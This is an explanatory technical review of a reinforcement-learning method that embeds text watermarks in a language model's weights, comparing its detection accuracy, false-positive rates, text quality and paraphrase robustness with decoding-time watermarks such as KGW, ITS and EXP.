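# Watermarking a language model through reinforcement learning: the method of Xu, Yao and Liu (2024)

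## What the method is and how it is trained

A text watermark is a signal in a language model's output that readers do not notice but an algorithm can detect. Most methods add the watermark through the program that picks each word from the model's predictions, and leave the model itself unchanged. In *Learning to Watermark LLM-generated Text via Reinforcement Learning* (March 2024), Xu, Yao and Liu of ByteDance Research proposed changing the model instead. They train it together with a second language model, the detector, and each adjusts to the other until the detector can easily recognise the first model's text. The signal is then in the model's weights, the numbers that a neural network learns during training, so ordinary generation produces it. A developer could in principle publish such a model without also releasing an unwatermarked version.

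The main use of watermarks is to trace misuse. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, mention election manipulation by automated accounts, fake news, and cheating on essays and coding assignments. They add that people who assemble training data for later models need some way to keep machine-written text out of it. A watermark detector estimates whether one particular model produced a text, whereas the general AI detectors that schools and publishers buy look for stylistic patterns that many models share.

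### Watermarks in the sampling program

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 or more. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and a sampling program draws the next token at random using those probabilities. A decoding-time watermark changes this last stage without changing the model's weights.

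The best-known example is the scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues (KGW). Before drawing each token, the sampling program computes a hash of the previous one (a random-looking number that is always the same for the same token) and uses it to seed a random number generator. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list, which holds a fixed share g of the tokens, and a "red" list with the rest. The program adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and draws from the new probabilities. With δ = 2, the odds of any green token against any red one rise about sevenfold. When one token already has nearly all the probability, as "Obama" does after "Barack", adding δ changes almost nothing. This protects the quality of the text, but predictable passages are only weakly watermarked as a result.

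Detection needs no access to the model. Anyone who knows the hash function and the generator can rebuild the lists from the text and count the green tokens. A writer who knows nothing of the lists will hit green about a share g of the time, so for T tokens of which G are green the test statistic is

z = (G − gT) / √(T · g · (1 − g))

A large z means the text has more green tokens than chance would explain, and the p-value is the probability of such an excess in unmarked text. In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, with g = 0.25, a 36-token passage contains 28 green tokens when 9 would be expected by chance, which gives a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. If the detector flags only texts with z above 4, it should wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

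*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) replaced the green list with a secret sequence of random numbers. Its ITS scheme (inverse transform sampling) lays the tokens' probabilities end to end in a secret order, as segments of a line of length 1, and picks the token whose segment contains the next secret number. Its EXP scheme (exponential minimum sampling) gives every token a secret random number u between 0 and 1 at each step and picks the token with the smallest value of −log(u)/p, where p is the model's probability for that token. Averaged over all possible keys, both schemes choose each token with the probability the model gives it, a property that Kuditipudi and colleagues call "distortion-free". Their detector searches for the stretch of the secret sequence that best fits the text.

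Companies now deploy watermarks of this general kind. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), future Claude models will use a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind scheme in which a key and the few preceding words determine which candidate word is chosen. This works because Anthropic runs the model on its own servers, and users have no access to the sampling program.

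The watermarks that KGW, ITS and EXP add during sampling no longer protect a model once its weights are published. Anyone who downloads the weights can use an ordinary sampling program, which draws from the model's plain probabilities without a green list or secret key. They get unmarked text without having to attack the watermark or even know that it exists. A developer who releases a model with one of these samplers has therefore released the unmarked model as well, which for Xu and colleagues defeats the purpose of protecting the developer's intellectual property. A watermark for published models has to be embedded in the weights, so that the plain probabilities already carry it.

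EU law does not oblige developers to solve this problem. The duty to mark generated text in machine-readable form, which took effect on 2 August 2026, applies only to providers of AI systems such as chatbots (European Commission, 2026). The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) encourages but does not require signatories who provide the underlying models, with or without open weights, to build in watermarking at the model level. This would help companies that build systems on those models comply with the duty.

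Developers can put a watermark into a model's weights in more than one way. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) sorts watermarks by the stage at which developers add them. It places the reinforcement-learning method in the training stage, along with distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's watermarked output. These methods help only if the unmarked original model stays private. Someone who has the watermarked weights can also train them further, and Xu and colleagues did not test whether their watermark survives that.

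### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The method adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers commonly use to make a language model follow human preferences. RLHF begins with a reward model, a language model that outputs a single number r(x, y) rating the answer y to the prompt x. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher number.

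The language model then learns to raise this score, usually through Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. PPO raises the probability of the tokens in answers that scored higher than expected, lowers it for the others, and limits how much a single update can change the model.

Left to itself, this process tends to go wrong. A reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data, and a language model under pressure to score well will find strange text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from its starting point. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they separate. In the version that Xu and colleagues use, PPO maximises

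E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π_θ(y|x) / π_o(y|x) ) ] − γ · KL( π_o(y|x), π_θ(y|x) )

Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the text y after the prompt x, π_o(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives it, and E is the average over prompts and the model's own answers. The β term charges the model for each text that it has made more probable than the original did. The γ term measures the same drift from the other side and penalises the model for abandoning text that the original would have written. (The paper prints a plus sign before this last term, which would reward drift in a quantity that PPO maximises; a penalty needs the minus.)

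An example with invented numbers shows the effect of β, here set to 0.1, with the γ term left out. One text scores 2.0 and has a log-ratio of 4, so the model in training assigns it about 55 times the probability that the original model did. Its reward is 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6. A second text scores 2.3 but has a log-ratio of 10, or about 22,000 times the original probability. Its reward is 2.3 − 1.0 = 1.3, so PPO will favour the first text.

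### The detector as reward model

Xu and colleagues replace the reward model used in RLHF with a watermark detector. Like a reward model, their detector D is a language model that takes a prompt and a text and returns one number, but this number rates how likely it is that the watermarked model wrote the text. PPO trains the language model to produce text that scores higher and is therefore easier to detect. The KL penalty, which in ordinary RLHF keeps the model from exploiting the reward model, here also keeps the watermark from lowering the text's quality.

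With θ_d for the weights of the detector, θ_w for those of the watermarked model and θ_o for those of the original, the joint objective is

min over θ_d and θ_w of E[ D(x, y_nw; θ_d) − D(x, f(x; θ_w); θ_d) ] + λ · Reg(θ_w, θ_o)

The text y_nw is unwatermarked, for instance a human answer to the prompt x, and f(x; θ_w) is the watermarked model's response to the same prompt. The bracketed term decreases as the detector's scores for the two kinds of text move apart. Reg, here the KL penalty, discourages departures from the original model, and λ sets its weight.

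Both models are trained to lower the same quantity, so their training is cooperative. The set-up resembles a generative adversarial network, an older technique in which one network is trained to produce fakes and another to detect them, except that the producer here is trained to make its output easier to detect rather than harder.

Ordinary gradient training cannot minimise this objective for the language model directly, because the detector scores randomly sampled tokens and gradients cannot pass back through the sampling step to the weights θ_w. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only the finished text and its score. Xu and colleagues therefore alternate between training the two models, using the following procedure.

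1. Pretrain the detector. Take a prompt and its human-written answer from the data, let the original model answer the same prompt, and train the detector to score the model's answer higher. No watermark exists yet; the result is a classifier that separates this model's writing from human writing.
2. Copy the original model. The copy will become the watermarked model.
3. Freeze the detector and update the copy with PPO, using D(x, y) as the reward.
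4. Freeze the copy, let it write fresh answers, and train the detector to separate these from the human ones.
5. Return to step 3 and repeat for a set number of iterations.

Step 4 departs from standard RLHF, in which the reward model normally stays fixed while the language model trains. Here the detector, which serves as the reward model, must keep training too, because the language model's output keeps changing.

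The detector's loss, in steps 1 and 4 alike, is the one that developers use for reward models:

−log σ( D(x, y_w) − D(x, y_nw) )

The text y_w comes from the model, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In most places Xu and colleagues write only the difference between the scores, and a footnote explains that they mean a log-sigmoid of it. For example, if the detector gives the watermarked text 2.0 and the human text 0.5, the difference is 1.5, σ(1.5) is about 0.82 and the loss is about 0.20. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69, and swapping the two scores would give 1.70. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 2.0 has no fixed meaning.

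The watermark signal is not chosen by anyone, but consists of whatever habits PPO finds that score well with the detector without incurring too large a KL penalty. Xu and colleagues believe that the watermark changes the meaning of the text more than particular tokens, but their printed samples leave some room for doubt. Among seven answers to unsafe or awkward questions from the smaller of their two models, five of the watermarked ones call the question unsuitable or inappropriate, and only one of the unwatermarked ones does. Seven answers prove little, but repeating a favourite phrase would be an easy way to make a model's text detectable.

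By default, the unwatermarked examples are all written by humans, so the detector isn't trained to reject text from other language models. Developers who want this have to add such text to the training data.

To check a text after training, the developer runs the detector once and compares the score with a threshold. Xu and colleagues set the threshold to catch a chosen share of watermarked texts, such as 99%, and then count how many human texts it wrongly flags. This gives weaker assurance than KGW, whose error rate can be calculated from the green list whatever the text is about. A trained classifier's error rate has to be measured, and, as Kuditipudi and colleagues point out about classifiers for machine-written text in general, it varies with the kind of text and cannot be guaranteed in advance. The detector also takes the prompt as an input. KGW, ITS and EXP don't use the prompt, which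 is useful because people often remove it when they publish generated text. Xu and colleagues report no test with the prompt missing.

### Adding the watermark during safety training

PPO is expensive, and Xu and colleagues recommend their method mainly to developers who are about to run RLHF anyway. In that case the model can learn both things at once from a combined reward:

α · r(x, y) + (1 − α) · D(x, y)

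The first part of the formula is the ordinary reward model's score, for example for safe answers, and the second is the detector's score. Setting α to 1 gives plain RLHF, and setting it to 0 trains only the watermark. Xu and colleagues use 0.5. Compared with plain RLHF, the method requires training and running one more reward model, and developers already tend to use several.

The experiments used two models from Meta, OPT-1.3B and Llama2-7B, each on two tasks. The first task was to continue news articles from C4, a large collection of web text, for 128 tokens. The second, which used the combined reward, was to answer questions from a Peking University (PKU) safety dataset. OPT-1.3B trained for 10,000 steps with four examples per step. Because of limits on memory and running time, Llama2-7B trained for 5,000 steps with one example per step, an eighth as much data for a model about five times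 the size. The coefficient β was 0.1 for both models, while γ was 0.01 for Llama2-7B and zero for OPT-1.3B, so the printed sign error does not affect the smaller model.

Each detector is much smaller than the language model it is paired with. The commands in Xu, Yao and Liu's code repository *Learning to Watermark LLM* (2024) use a detector of 350 million weights from the same family for OPT-1.3B, and one of 1.1 billion for Llama2-7B. They also turn on low-rank adapters (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer weights. LoRA leaves a large weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so that the model computes with W + BA. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million weights, while adapters of rank 8, a common size, hold 65,536. Training fewer weights helps the training fit on a single data-centre graphics card. For a public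 release, though, the developer would have to add BA into W and publish only the sum, because a user who received the adapter as a separate file could leave it out.

### Claimed advantages and conceded costs

Xu and colleagues claim five advantages over decoding-time watermarks. By design, the watermark adds no computation during text generation, and the developer can release the weights without releasing an unwatermarked model. The other three are empirical claims that detection is more accurate, that the watermark resists paraphrasing better, and that it can adapt to a new attack if altered watermarked texts are added to the training data. They also suggest that their watermark may be harder to forge than KGW's because an attacker has no explicit rule to imitate, but they did not test this.

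Xu, Yao and Liu concede three drawbacks. Fine-tuning takes computing power that KGW does not need, and it requires suitable training data, namely prompts with unwatermarked answers. Combining the watermark with RLHF reduces both burdens. It does not reduce the computation needed for detection, which runs a language model over every text checked, while KGW only counts green tokens. The method could still suit a company that generates enormous amounts of text and checks little of it, but a platform that wanted to screen every post would have to run the model on each one.

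The paper appeared again as Xu, Yao and Liu (2025), *Learning to Watermark LLM-Generated Text via Reinforcement Learning*, at WMARK, a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The abstract describes the same method and adds "no generation overhead" to the method's listed advantages.

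## How well the detector recognises unaltered text

To test detection, Xu and colleagues had the watermarked model respond to 1,000 prompts, then ran the detector on these responses and on the human-written ones from the same data, all unedited. As in training, the tasks were continuing news articles (C4) and answering safety questions (PKU).

The AUC is the chance that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With 1,000 texts of each kind there are a million pairs, and an AUC of 0.9985 means the detector ranks about 1,500 of them wrongly. FPR@99 is the false positive rate, or share of human texts wrongly flagged, when the threshold is low enough to catch 99% of the watermarked texts. It is the harder test, because the detector can miss only the ten lowest-scoring watermarked texts.

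The table gives the AUC, with FPR@99 in brackets. KGW, ITS and EXP are the decoding-time watermarks described earlier. In the "Detector only" version, Xu and colleagues trained the detector but left the language model unchanged.

| Model and task | KGW | ITS | EXP | Detector only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, news | 0.9698 (57.7%) | 0.9976 (0.0%) | 0.9777 (100.0%) | 0.9820 (34.6%) | 0.9985 (0.9%) |
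| OPT-1.3B, safety | 0.7930 (81.8%) | 0.8208 (67.8%) | 0.3224 (99.8%) | 0.9904 (8.3%) | 0.9997 (0.4%) |
| Llama2-7B, news | 0.9509 (76.1%) | 0.9979 (1.2%) | 0.9726 (100.0%) | 0.9963 (1.3%) | 0.9989 (0.1%) |
| Llama2-7B, safety | 0.8613 (82.5%) | 0.8177 (60.4%) | 0.7370 (98.4%) | 0.9864 (17.0%) | 0.9947 (3.8%) |

The full method has the highest AUC in every row. On news, its lead over ITS is tiny, and ITS has the better FPR@99 for OPT-1.3B. The full method's weakest result is for Llama2-7B on the safety questions, which Xu and colleagues attribute to training on only 5,000 examples.

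The decoding-time watermarks do far worse on the safety questions than on news. Xu and colleagues do not discuss why, but the length of the answers is probably part of the reason. The unwatermarked OPT-1.3B answers a request for a senator's home address with just "No.", which leaves almost no tokens for KGW to count. With a quarter of the vocabulary green, a text of T tokens that are all green has a z-score of √(3T), so it needs at least six tokens to score above 4. The learned detector has no minimum length and can recognise a short answer by its wording. EXP's AUC of 0.3224 is well below guessing, which lack of signal doesn't explain. Human answers must have scored systematically higher, perhaps because they differ in length.

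KGW can also do much better than these figures on longer text. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) applied it to 200-token continuations of scientific papers, books and Wikipedia articles. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, they detected between 91% and 99.8% of the watermarked texts, depending on the dataset and model. The size of the learned method's advantage over KGW therefore depends on text length and on how strongly KGW favours green tokens.

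### False alarms when watermarked text is rare

Half the texts in these tests were watermarked. A platform that screens posts or essays would find a much smaller share, and false alarms could then outnumber correct flags. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 texts are watermarked and the detector catches 99% of them, or 990. At a false positive rate of 3.8%, the result for Llama2-7B on safety questions, it would also flag about 3,760 of the 99,000 unwatermarked texts, so only about one flag in five would be correct. At 0.1%, the best of the four results, it would flag 99 unwatermarked texts, and about 91% of its flags would be correct.

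The 0.1% figure is uncertain because it comes from one false alarm in 1,000 human texts. *TANGO* (2026) tests a green-list watermark on a different type of language model. Its detector flagged none of 500 unwatermarked web texts, but the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate still reached 0.74%. By the same calculation, one false alarm in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.56%, which would mean about 550 false alarms in the example above instead of 99.

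FPR@99 also takes its threshold from the test texts, whereas someone who runs a detector must fix the threshold beforehand. In *OpenMarkX*, a platform for testing watermarks in published models, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this for their own method. They set the threshold so that 1% of a separate collection of human texts would score above it, and kept it unchanged for the evaluation.

### Text quality

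A watermark is easy to detect if the model is allowed to write badly, so Xu and colleagues also measured quality. For news text, they used log-perplexity, the average of −log p over a text's tokens, where p is the probability that a scoring language model gives each token. Lower values mean more predictable text. Watermarked text from OPT-1.3B scores 2.42, compared with 2.45 for text from the model without a watermark and 2.53 for KGW.

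ITS and EXP score 3.13 and 3.16, a large gap for watermarks that are supposed to be distortion-free. Xu and colleagues suspect that the sampling program causes it. Their own model chooses among the 50 most likely tokens at each step, which usually gives more fluent text, and they could not adapt ITS and EXP to do the same. If they are right, the gap is weak evidence that the watermarks distort the text.

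The Llama2-7B figures, which run from 8.3 for the full method to 10.1 for EXP, are harder to interpret because Xu and colleagues do not name their scoring model or explain the scale. If they are natural logarithms of perplexity, 8.3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 4,000. Bakshi and colleagues measured a perplexity of about 13 for watermarked text from the same base model, using Llama-2-13B as the scorer. The figures from Xu and colleagues are therefore useful only for comparing methods with each other.

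Xu, Yao and Liu scored the safety answers with a model released with the dataset. The watermark raised OPT-1.3B's score from 10.46 to 10.73 and lowered Llama2-7B's from 2.95 to 2.70. The conclusion that watermarking does not harm the model's usefulness fits three of the four comparisons, and the exception, Llama2-7B's drop, is small.

Perplexity and safety scores both miss many faults. Repetition improves a text's perplexity score, because a sentence that has already appeared is easy to predict. One of the printed Llama2-7B samples, a watermarked story about a fire, has the same sentence about food and clothing three times in a row. The unwatermarked sample also repeats itself, so the watermark is not clearly the cause. Perplexity also does not measure whether a news story is true. A model can get a high safety score even if it refuses harmless questions. Both versions of OPT-1.3B, for instance,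 decline to say how mobsters make most of their money.

Bakshi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that perplexity does not reliably measure how much a watermark degrades a model, so they also gave their watermarked models three standard tests of reasoning and reading comprehension. The 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues includes no such tests and no ratings by human readers.

### How much of the accuracy comes from the watermark

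The detector-only version shows how much of the accuracy comes from changing the language model. Its text contains no watermark, yet its AUC is between 0.982 and 0.996, and it beats KGW on every detection measure that Xu and colleagues report. The test compares a model's text with human text, and a classifier can learn the patterns typical of OPT-1.3B and Llama2-7B even when those models are unaltered.

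Training the language model as well as the detector mainly helps with the hardest texts. For OPT-1.3B on news, the AUC rises only from 0.982 to 0.9985, but FPR@99 falls from 34.6% to 0.9%. In the base-rate example, this reduces false alarms from about 34,000 to about 900. FPR@99 also falls in the other three cases, from 8.3% to 0.4%, from 1.3% to 0.1% and from 17.0% to 3.8%. Training the model therefore makes its text easier to recognise, although most of the separation that the AUC measures already existed before training.

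The comparison with KGW is uneven for the same reason. KGW's detector counts only green tokens, so it treats all unwatermarked text alike, whatever its source. The learned detector can use any difference between the model's text and human writing, including traits the model shares with other language models.

Xu and colleagues did test this last possibility. They ran the detector for OPT-1.3B on that model's watermarked text and on unwatermarked text from Llama2-7B, then repeated the test with the models swapped. They also trained a second version of each watermarked model and detector, adding the other model's text to the unwatermarked training examples. The table gives the AUC in each case.

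| Model and task | Human examples only: against human text | Human examples only: against the other model | Other model's text added: against human text | Other model's text added: against the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, news | 0.9985 | 0.9053 | 0.9976 | 0.9994 |
| OPT-1.3B, safety | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.9994 | 1.0 |
| Llama2-7B, news | 0.9986 | 0.9903 | 0.9974 | 0.9910 |
| Llama2-7B, safety | 0.9783 | 0.9633 | 0.8929 | 0.9901 |

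For OPT-1.3B on news, the AUC drops from 0.9985 to 0.9053, so Llama2-7B's text outscores the watermarked text in almost one pair in ten. Xu and colleagues call such problems minor, and adding the other model's text to the training data does remove this one. But for Llama2-7B on safety questions the same addition lowers the AUC against human text from 0.9783 to 0.8929, a loss that they do not discuss. (The 0.9783 is itself lower than the 0.9947 in the main results. KGW's figure for the same case also differs between the two tables, so the texts or training runs may have been different.)

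Each test involved only one other model, whose text the developers could collect in advance. A deployed detector would receive text from dozens of models, including some released after it was trained. These experiments do not show how many of those models it would mistake for the watermarked model.

Xu and colleagues never compare the watermarked model with the original, unwatermarked model, which would be the most direct test of the watermark. The two models write in nearly the same way, so a detector that could tell their texts apart would have to rely on what the training added. The detector may struggle with this test, because the first stage of training teaches it to give the original model's text high scores, and later stages never show it that text as an unwatermarked example.

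Confusing the original model with the watermarked one may do little harm to a company that keeps the original private, since the company owns both. The confusion matters more for a model like Llama2-7B, whose original weights are public. Anyone can generate text with those weights, and the detector might attribute that text to the watermarked release.

### No guaranteed error rate

Unlike KGW's detector, the learned detector gives no p-value. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists whether statistical guarantees are viable for this method as an unexplored question. A school that relied on the detector could report how often it had been wrong about news articles, but a student could not infer from that how likely it was to be wrong about a chemistry essay.

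Some later watermarks have the same weakness. OpenStamp, the method of Bakshi and colleagues, makes a small change to the last layer of the model and scores a text by how much more probable it is under the changed model than under the original:

score = (1/T) · Σ log( p_wm(x_t | x_<t) / p_orig(x_t | x_<t) )

Here x_t is the token at position t, x_<t are the tokens before it, and p_wm and p_orig are the two models' probabilities. Bakshi and colleagues concede that this is not a formal statistical test. The typical score of unwatermarked text varies with who or what wrote it, so there is no single distribution from which to calculate p-values. They accept this limitation because the score detects more than counting green tokens does.

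P-values need checking against real text. The theory behind green lists assumes that matches at different positions are independent, but in the natural text that *TANGO* examined, the colours of nearby tokens were correlated. The average score was −0.46 instead of the expected zero, which in that case made false alarms rarer than predicted. *VOW* (2026), another watermark with a green list, passed a much larger check. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, its detector flagged 6 of a million unwatermarked texts, when about 10 were expected. *TextSeal* (2026) describes a similar check on a million Wikipedia passages.

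A developer could also run the learned detector on a million human texts. This would measure the error rate far more precisely than 1,000 texts can, but still only for the kinds of text in the sample. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026), a review of how watermarks work in practice, recommends that detectors report the kind of text used for calibration and the expected false positive rate along with the score. It also recommends treating the result in serious cases as one piece of evidence, not as proof.

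A model can be trained to be detectable without giving up a guaranteed false positive rate. *MarkTune* (2025) also fine-tunes the model with a detection score as the reward, but takes the score from an existing statistical test called GaussMark. GaussMark adds secret random noise to some of the model's weights. To check a text, its detector calculates how those weights would have to change to make the text more probable, and measures how closely the direction of that change matches the noise. If the writer had no access to the noise or to the watermarked model, any match is due to chance, and the score follows a standard normal distribution whatever the text is about. The developer can therefore calculate the threshold for any false positive rate, and MarkTune's training preserves this property. *Optimal Watermark Generation under Type I and Type II Errors* (2025) criticises Xu and colleagues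 for choosing the weights in their reward by experiment, and derives a reward whose only maximum is the mathematically optimal watermarked model.

### The need for the prompt

The learned detector needs the prompt as well as the text, and the prompt is often missing. Xue and colleagues say that this limits the method's "practicality in real-world settings", and they make the same criticism of GaussMark. OpenStamp does not have this problem, as Bakshi and colleagues found that its scores with and without the prompt differed only slightly, mostly at the start of the text. The learned detector might also work nearly as well without the prompt, or a developer could train it on responses alone, but Xu and colleagues tried neither.

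A company that runs the model on its own servers may have the prompt in its logs. To find it, however, the company would have to match the suspicious text to a logged conversation, which would usually include the response as well. If the text is unaltered, finding that response already shows where the text came from. Logs don't help once the weights are public, because the developer never sees the prompts of users who run the model on their own machines.

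## How well detection survives word changes and paraphrasing

People often edit generated text before they publish it, sometimes to hide its origin. Xu and colleagues tested whether detection survives replacing tokens at random or paraphrasing with another language model. The paper describes changes only to the watermarked texts, so the human texts in the comparison were apparently unaltered.

### Random substitution

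The substitution test replaced 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens in each watermarked text with random tokens from the vocabulary. The table gives the AUC for the learned detector without special training, and for the three decoding-time watermarks at 50%.

| Model and task | Unaltered | 10% | 20% | 50% | KGW, 50% | ITS, 50% | EXP, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, news | 0.9985 | 0.9746 | 0.9419 | 0.6609 | 0.7077 | 0.9987 | 1.0 |
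| OPT-1.3B, safety | 0.9997 | 0.9963 | 0.9153 | 0.5764 | 0.6252 | 0.7858 | 0.2004 |
| Llama2-7B, news | 0.9989 | 0.8591 | 0.5423 | 0.1562 | 0.6690 | 0.8815 | 0.9457 |
| Llama2-7B, safety | 0.9947 | 0.9655 | 0.8784 | 0.5758 | 0.6869 | 0.7476 | 0.5710 |

With 10% of the tokens replaced, the learned detector stays above 0.96 in three of the four cases. For Llama2-7B on news, it falls to 0.8591, and with 20% replaced it is close to guessing. With 50% replaced, even KGW does better than the learned detector in every case.

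ITS and EXP hold up well on news because Kuditipudi and colleagues designed them to withstand edits. The evidence from each token depends on a number from the secret sequence, not on the previous token, so replacing a token removes only that token's evidence. In KGW, the previous token determines the green list, so a token still counts as evidence only if the previous token is also unchanged. Replacing half the tokens at random leaves only about a quarter of neighbouring pairs intact.

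An AUC of 0.1562 is much worse than guessing. The detector still separates human text from altered watermarked text but ranks them the wrong way round, giving the human text the higher score in about 84% of random pairs. KGW should not fail like this. Random tokens are green about as often as the tokens in human text, so replacing more of a watermarked text with them moves KGW's AUC towards 0.5. The learned detector probably relies on how closely a text resembles the model's usual writing. If so, random tokens would make a watermarked text look even less like the model's work than a human article does. Reversing the scores would not help the developer, because unaltered watermarked text still scores high.

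Few people would publish text like this, because even at 10%, a 128-token news story contains about 13 nonsensical tokens. Paraphrasing is the more realistic test, since it leaves the text readable.

### Paraphrasing

The two paraphrasing models were Pegasus, which rewrites one sentence at a time, and DIPPER, which rewrites several sentences together and can split, merge or reorder them. Xu and colleagues ran each at three strengths. They raised the temperature for Pegasus, which makes word choice less predictable, and raised a setting for DIPPER that controls how much the wording and order change.

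Even without training on paraphrased texts, the learned method has a higher AUC than KGW, ITS and EXP in all 24 combinations of model, task, paraphraser and strength. The next table shows results for the strongest setting of each paraphraser. "Best other" is the highest AUC among the three decoding-time watermarks, and "trained" refers to versions of the learned method whose training data included watermarked texts paraphrased by Pegasus.

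| Model and task | Pegasus: learned | Pegasus: best other | Pegasus: trained | DIPPER: learned | DIPPER: best other | DIPPER: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, news | 0.9378 | 0.7534 | 0.9982 | 0.9431 | 0.7646 | 0.9913 |
| OPT-1.3B, safety | 0.9585 | 0.7867 | 0.9925 | 0.8428 | 0.8055 | 0.9476 |
| Llama2-7B, news | 0.8490 | 0.6965 | 1.0 | 0.9274 | 0.7429 | 0.9977 |
| Llama2-7B, safety | 0.8613 | 0.7685 | 0.9832 | 0.7782 | 0.6067 | 0.8659 |

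Detection is again weakest for Llama2-7B on safety questions. Under the strongest DIPPER setting, human answers score higher than the paraphrased watermarked ones in 22% of pairs. Training on Pegasus paraphrases reduces this share to 13%.

Xu and colleagues attribute the method's robustness to a watermark that lies in the meaning of the text, which a paraphraser preserves. A simpler possible explanation is that the detector responds to machine-written text in general, since a text rewritten by Pegasus or DIPPER is still machine-written. The paper doesn't report results for the detector-only version on altered text, which would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

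The paper also reports only the AUC for altered text, without the false positive rates that it gives for unaltered text. A detector can have a high AUC and still catch very few watermarked texts at a low false positive rate. Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *AliMark*, measured both AUC and detection rate on watermarked news text from OPT-1.3B that they had paraphrased with Pegasus. They tested two sentence-level watermarks, SimMark and PMark. SimMark had an AUC of 0.974, but its detector caught only 6.6% of the paraphrased texts at a false positive rate of 1%. PMark had a slightly lower AUC of 0.961 and caught 78.6%. The learned method often reaches AUCs of 0.93 to 0.96 after paraphrasing, but these figures therefore do not show how many texts it would catch at a low false positive rate.

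### Other watermarks under paraphrase

Later evaluations show that paraphrasing weakens nearly every text watermark, though the size of the effect differs between them. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark under Fire*, tested ten watermarks at a false positive rate of 1%. Under the stronger of two DIPPER settings, detection fell from about 99% to 49% for KGW and from nearly 100% to 50% for SynthID-Text. It fell to 74% for a scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues, and to 88% for a variant of KGW that uses the same green list for every token.

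The most relevant result in that comparison is for UPV, a decoding-time watermark that uses a neural network as its detector. It detected only 40% of unaltered texts and 8% after the stronger paraphrase. Liang and colleagues suggest that the network relies on features of the whole text, which rewriting disrupts, instead of adding up evidence from each token. Xu, Yao and Liu's detector also scores the whole text, but it is trained jointly with the language model, so it may not share UPV's weakness.

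Li and colleagues report much lower figures for OPT-1.3B news text paraphrased with DIPPER. At a false positive rate of 1%, they detected 0.6% of KGW texts and 5.8% of SynthID-Text ones. Their own watermark, which encodes secret bits in the meaning of each sentence, did best at 37%. Results for the same watermark also vary widely between papers. For KGW on OPT-1.3B news text paraphrased with Pegasus, Li and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.50, while Xu and colleagues measured 0.887 at their mildest setting. Text length and watermark settings probably account for much of the variation, so it is risky to rank methods across papers.

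Longer texts withstand rewriting better. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), 14 graduate students rewrote KGW-watermarked passages to try to remove the watermark. It was still detectable, but detection took about 800 tokens of text on average, more than six times the length of the news texts on which Xu, Yao and Liu tested their method.

As a group, watermarks embedded in a model's weights survive paraphrasing no better. Xue and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.90 and 0.87 for their method after DIPPER paraphrased the text at two settings. When a newer language model rewrote each text once, their detector caught 32% at a nominal false positive rate of 1%. Te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, train a green-list preference into a few sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. Their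 detector catches 92.5% of unaltered texts on average, but only 34.9% and 57.0% in two paraphrasing tests.

### Near-perfect scores after adversarial training

Xu and colleagues report surprisingly good results from adversarial training. They altered watermarked texts from the training set, labelled them as still watermarked, and trained the detector on them. After this training, the AUC with half the tokens replaced at random is 1.0 in three of the four cases and 0.9973 in the fourth. For Llama2-7B on news, it rises from 0.1562 to 1.0.

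In several cases the trained detector does better on text with randomly replaced tokens than on intact text. For OPT-1.3B on news, the AUC is 0.9939 with no replacements and 1.0 with half the tokens replaced. Random tokens cannot add evidence about who wrote a text, so if the human texts had been altered in the same way, even an ideal detector could do no better on the altered texts than on the originals.

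The training data may explain this. The paper describes adding altered watermarked text to the training data, but not altered human text. If none was added, every training example with random tokens would be labeled "watermarked", and a detector could classify all of them correctly by learning that random tokens mean a watermark. This is an inference from the tables and the description of the training, and the paper contains no test that would confirm it or rule it out.

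A higher AUC on altered text does not by itself prove that the learned detector is recognizing the alteration. EXP has no trained detector, yet its AUC on news from OPT-1.3B also rises, from 0.9777 to 1.0. Its lower AUC on unaltered text seems to come from a few failures. A threshold that catches 90% of watermarked texts flags no human texts, but one that catches 99% flags all of them. About 2% of the watermarked texts probably scored below every human text, and it is unclear why this did not happen after substitution. The stronger reasons to suspect the learned detector are that it failed badly before the extra training and that this training made the alteration itself a reliable clue.

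The same doubt applies to paraphrasing. Training on Pegasus paraphrases also improves detection of text paraphrased by DIPPER, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that the method adapts to new attacks. The reported figures are compatible with two explanations. The detector may have learned to recognise machine paraphrase in general, or it may have learned to use features that survive rewriting while the language model learned to produce more of them.

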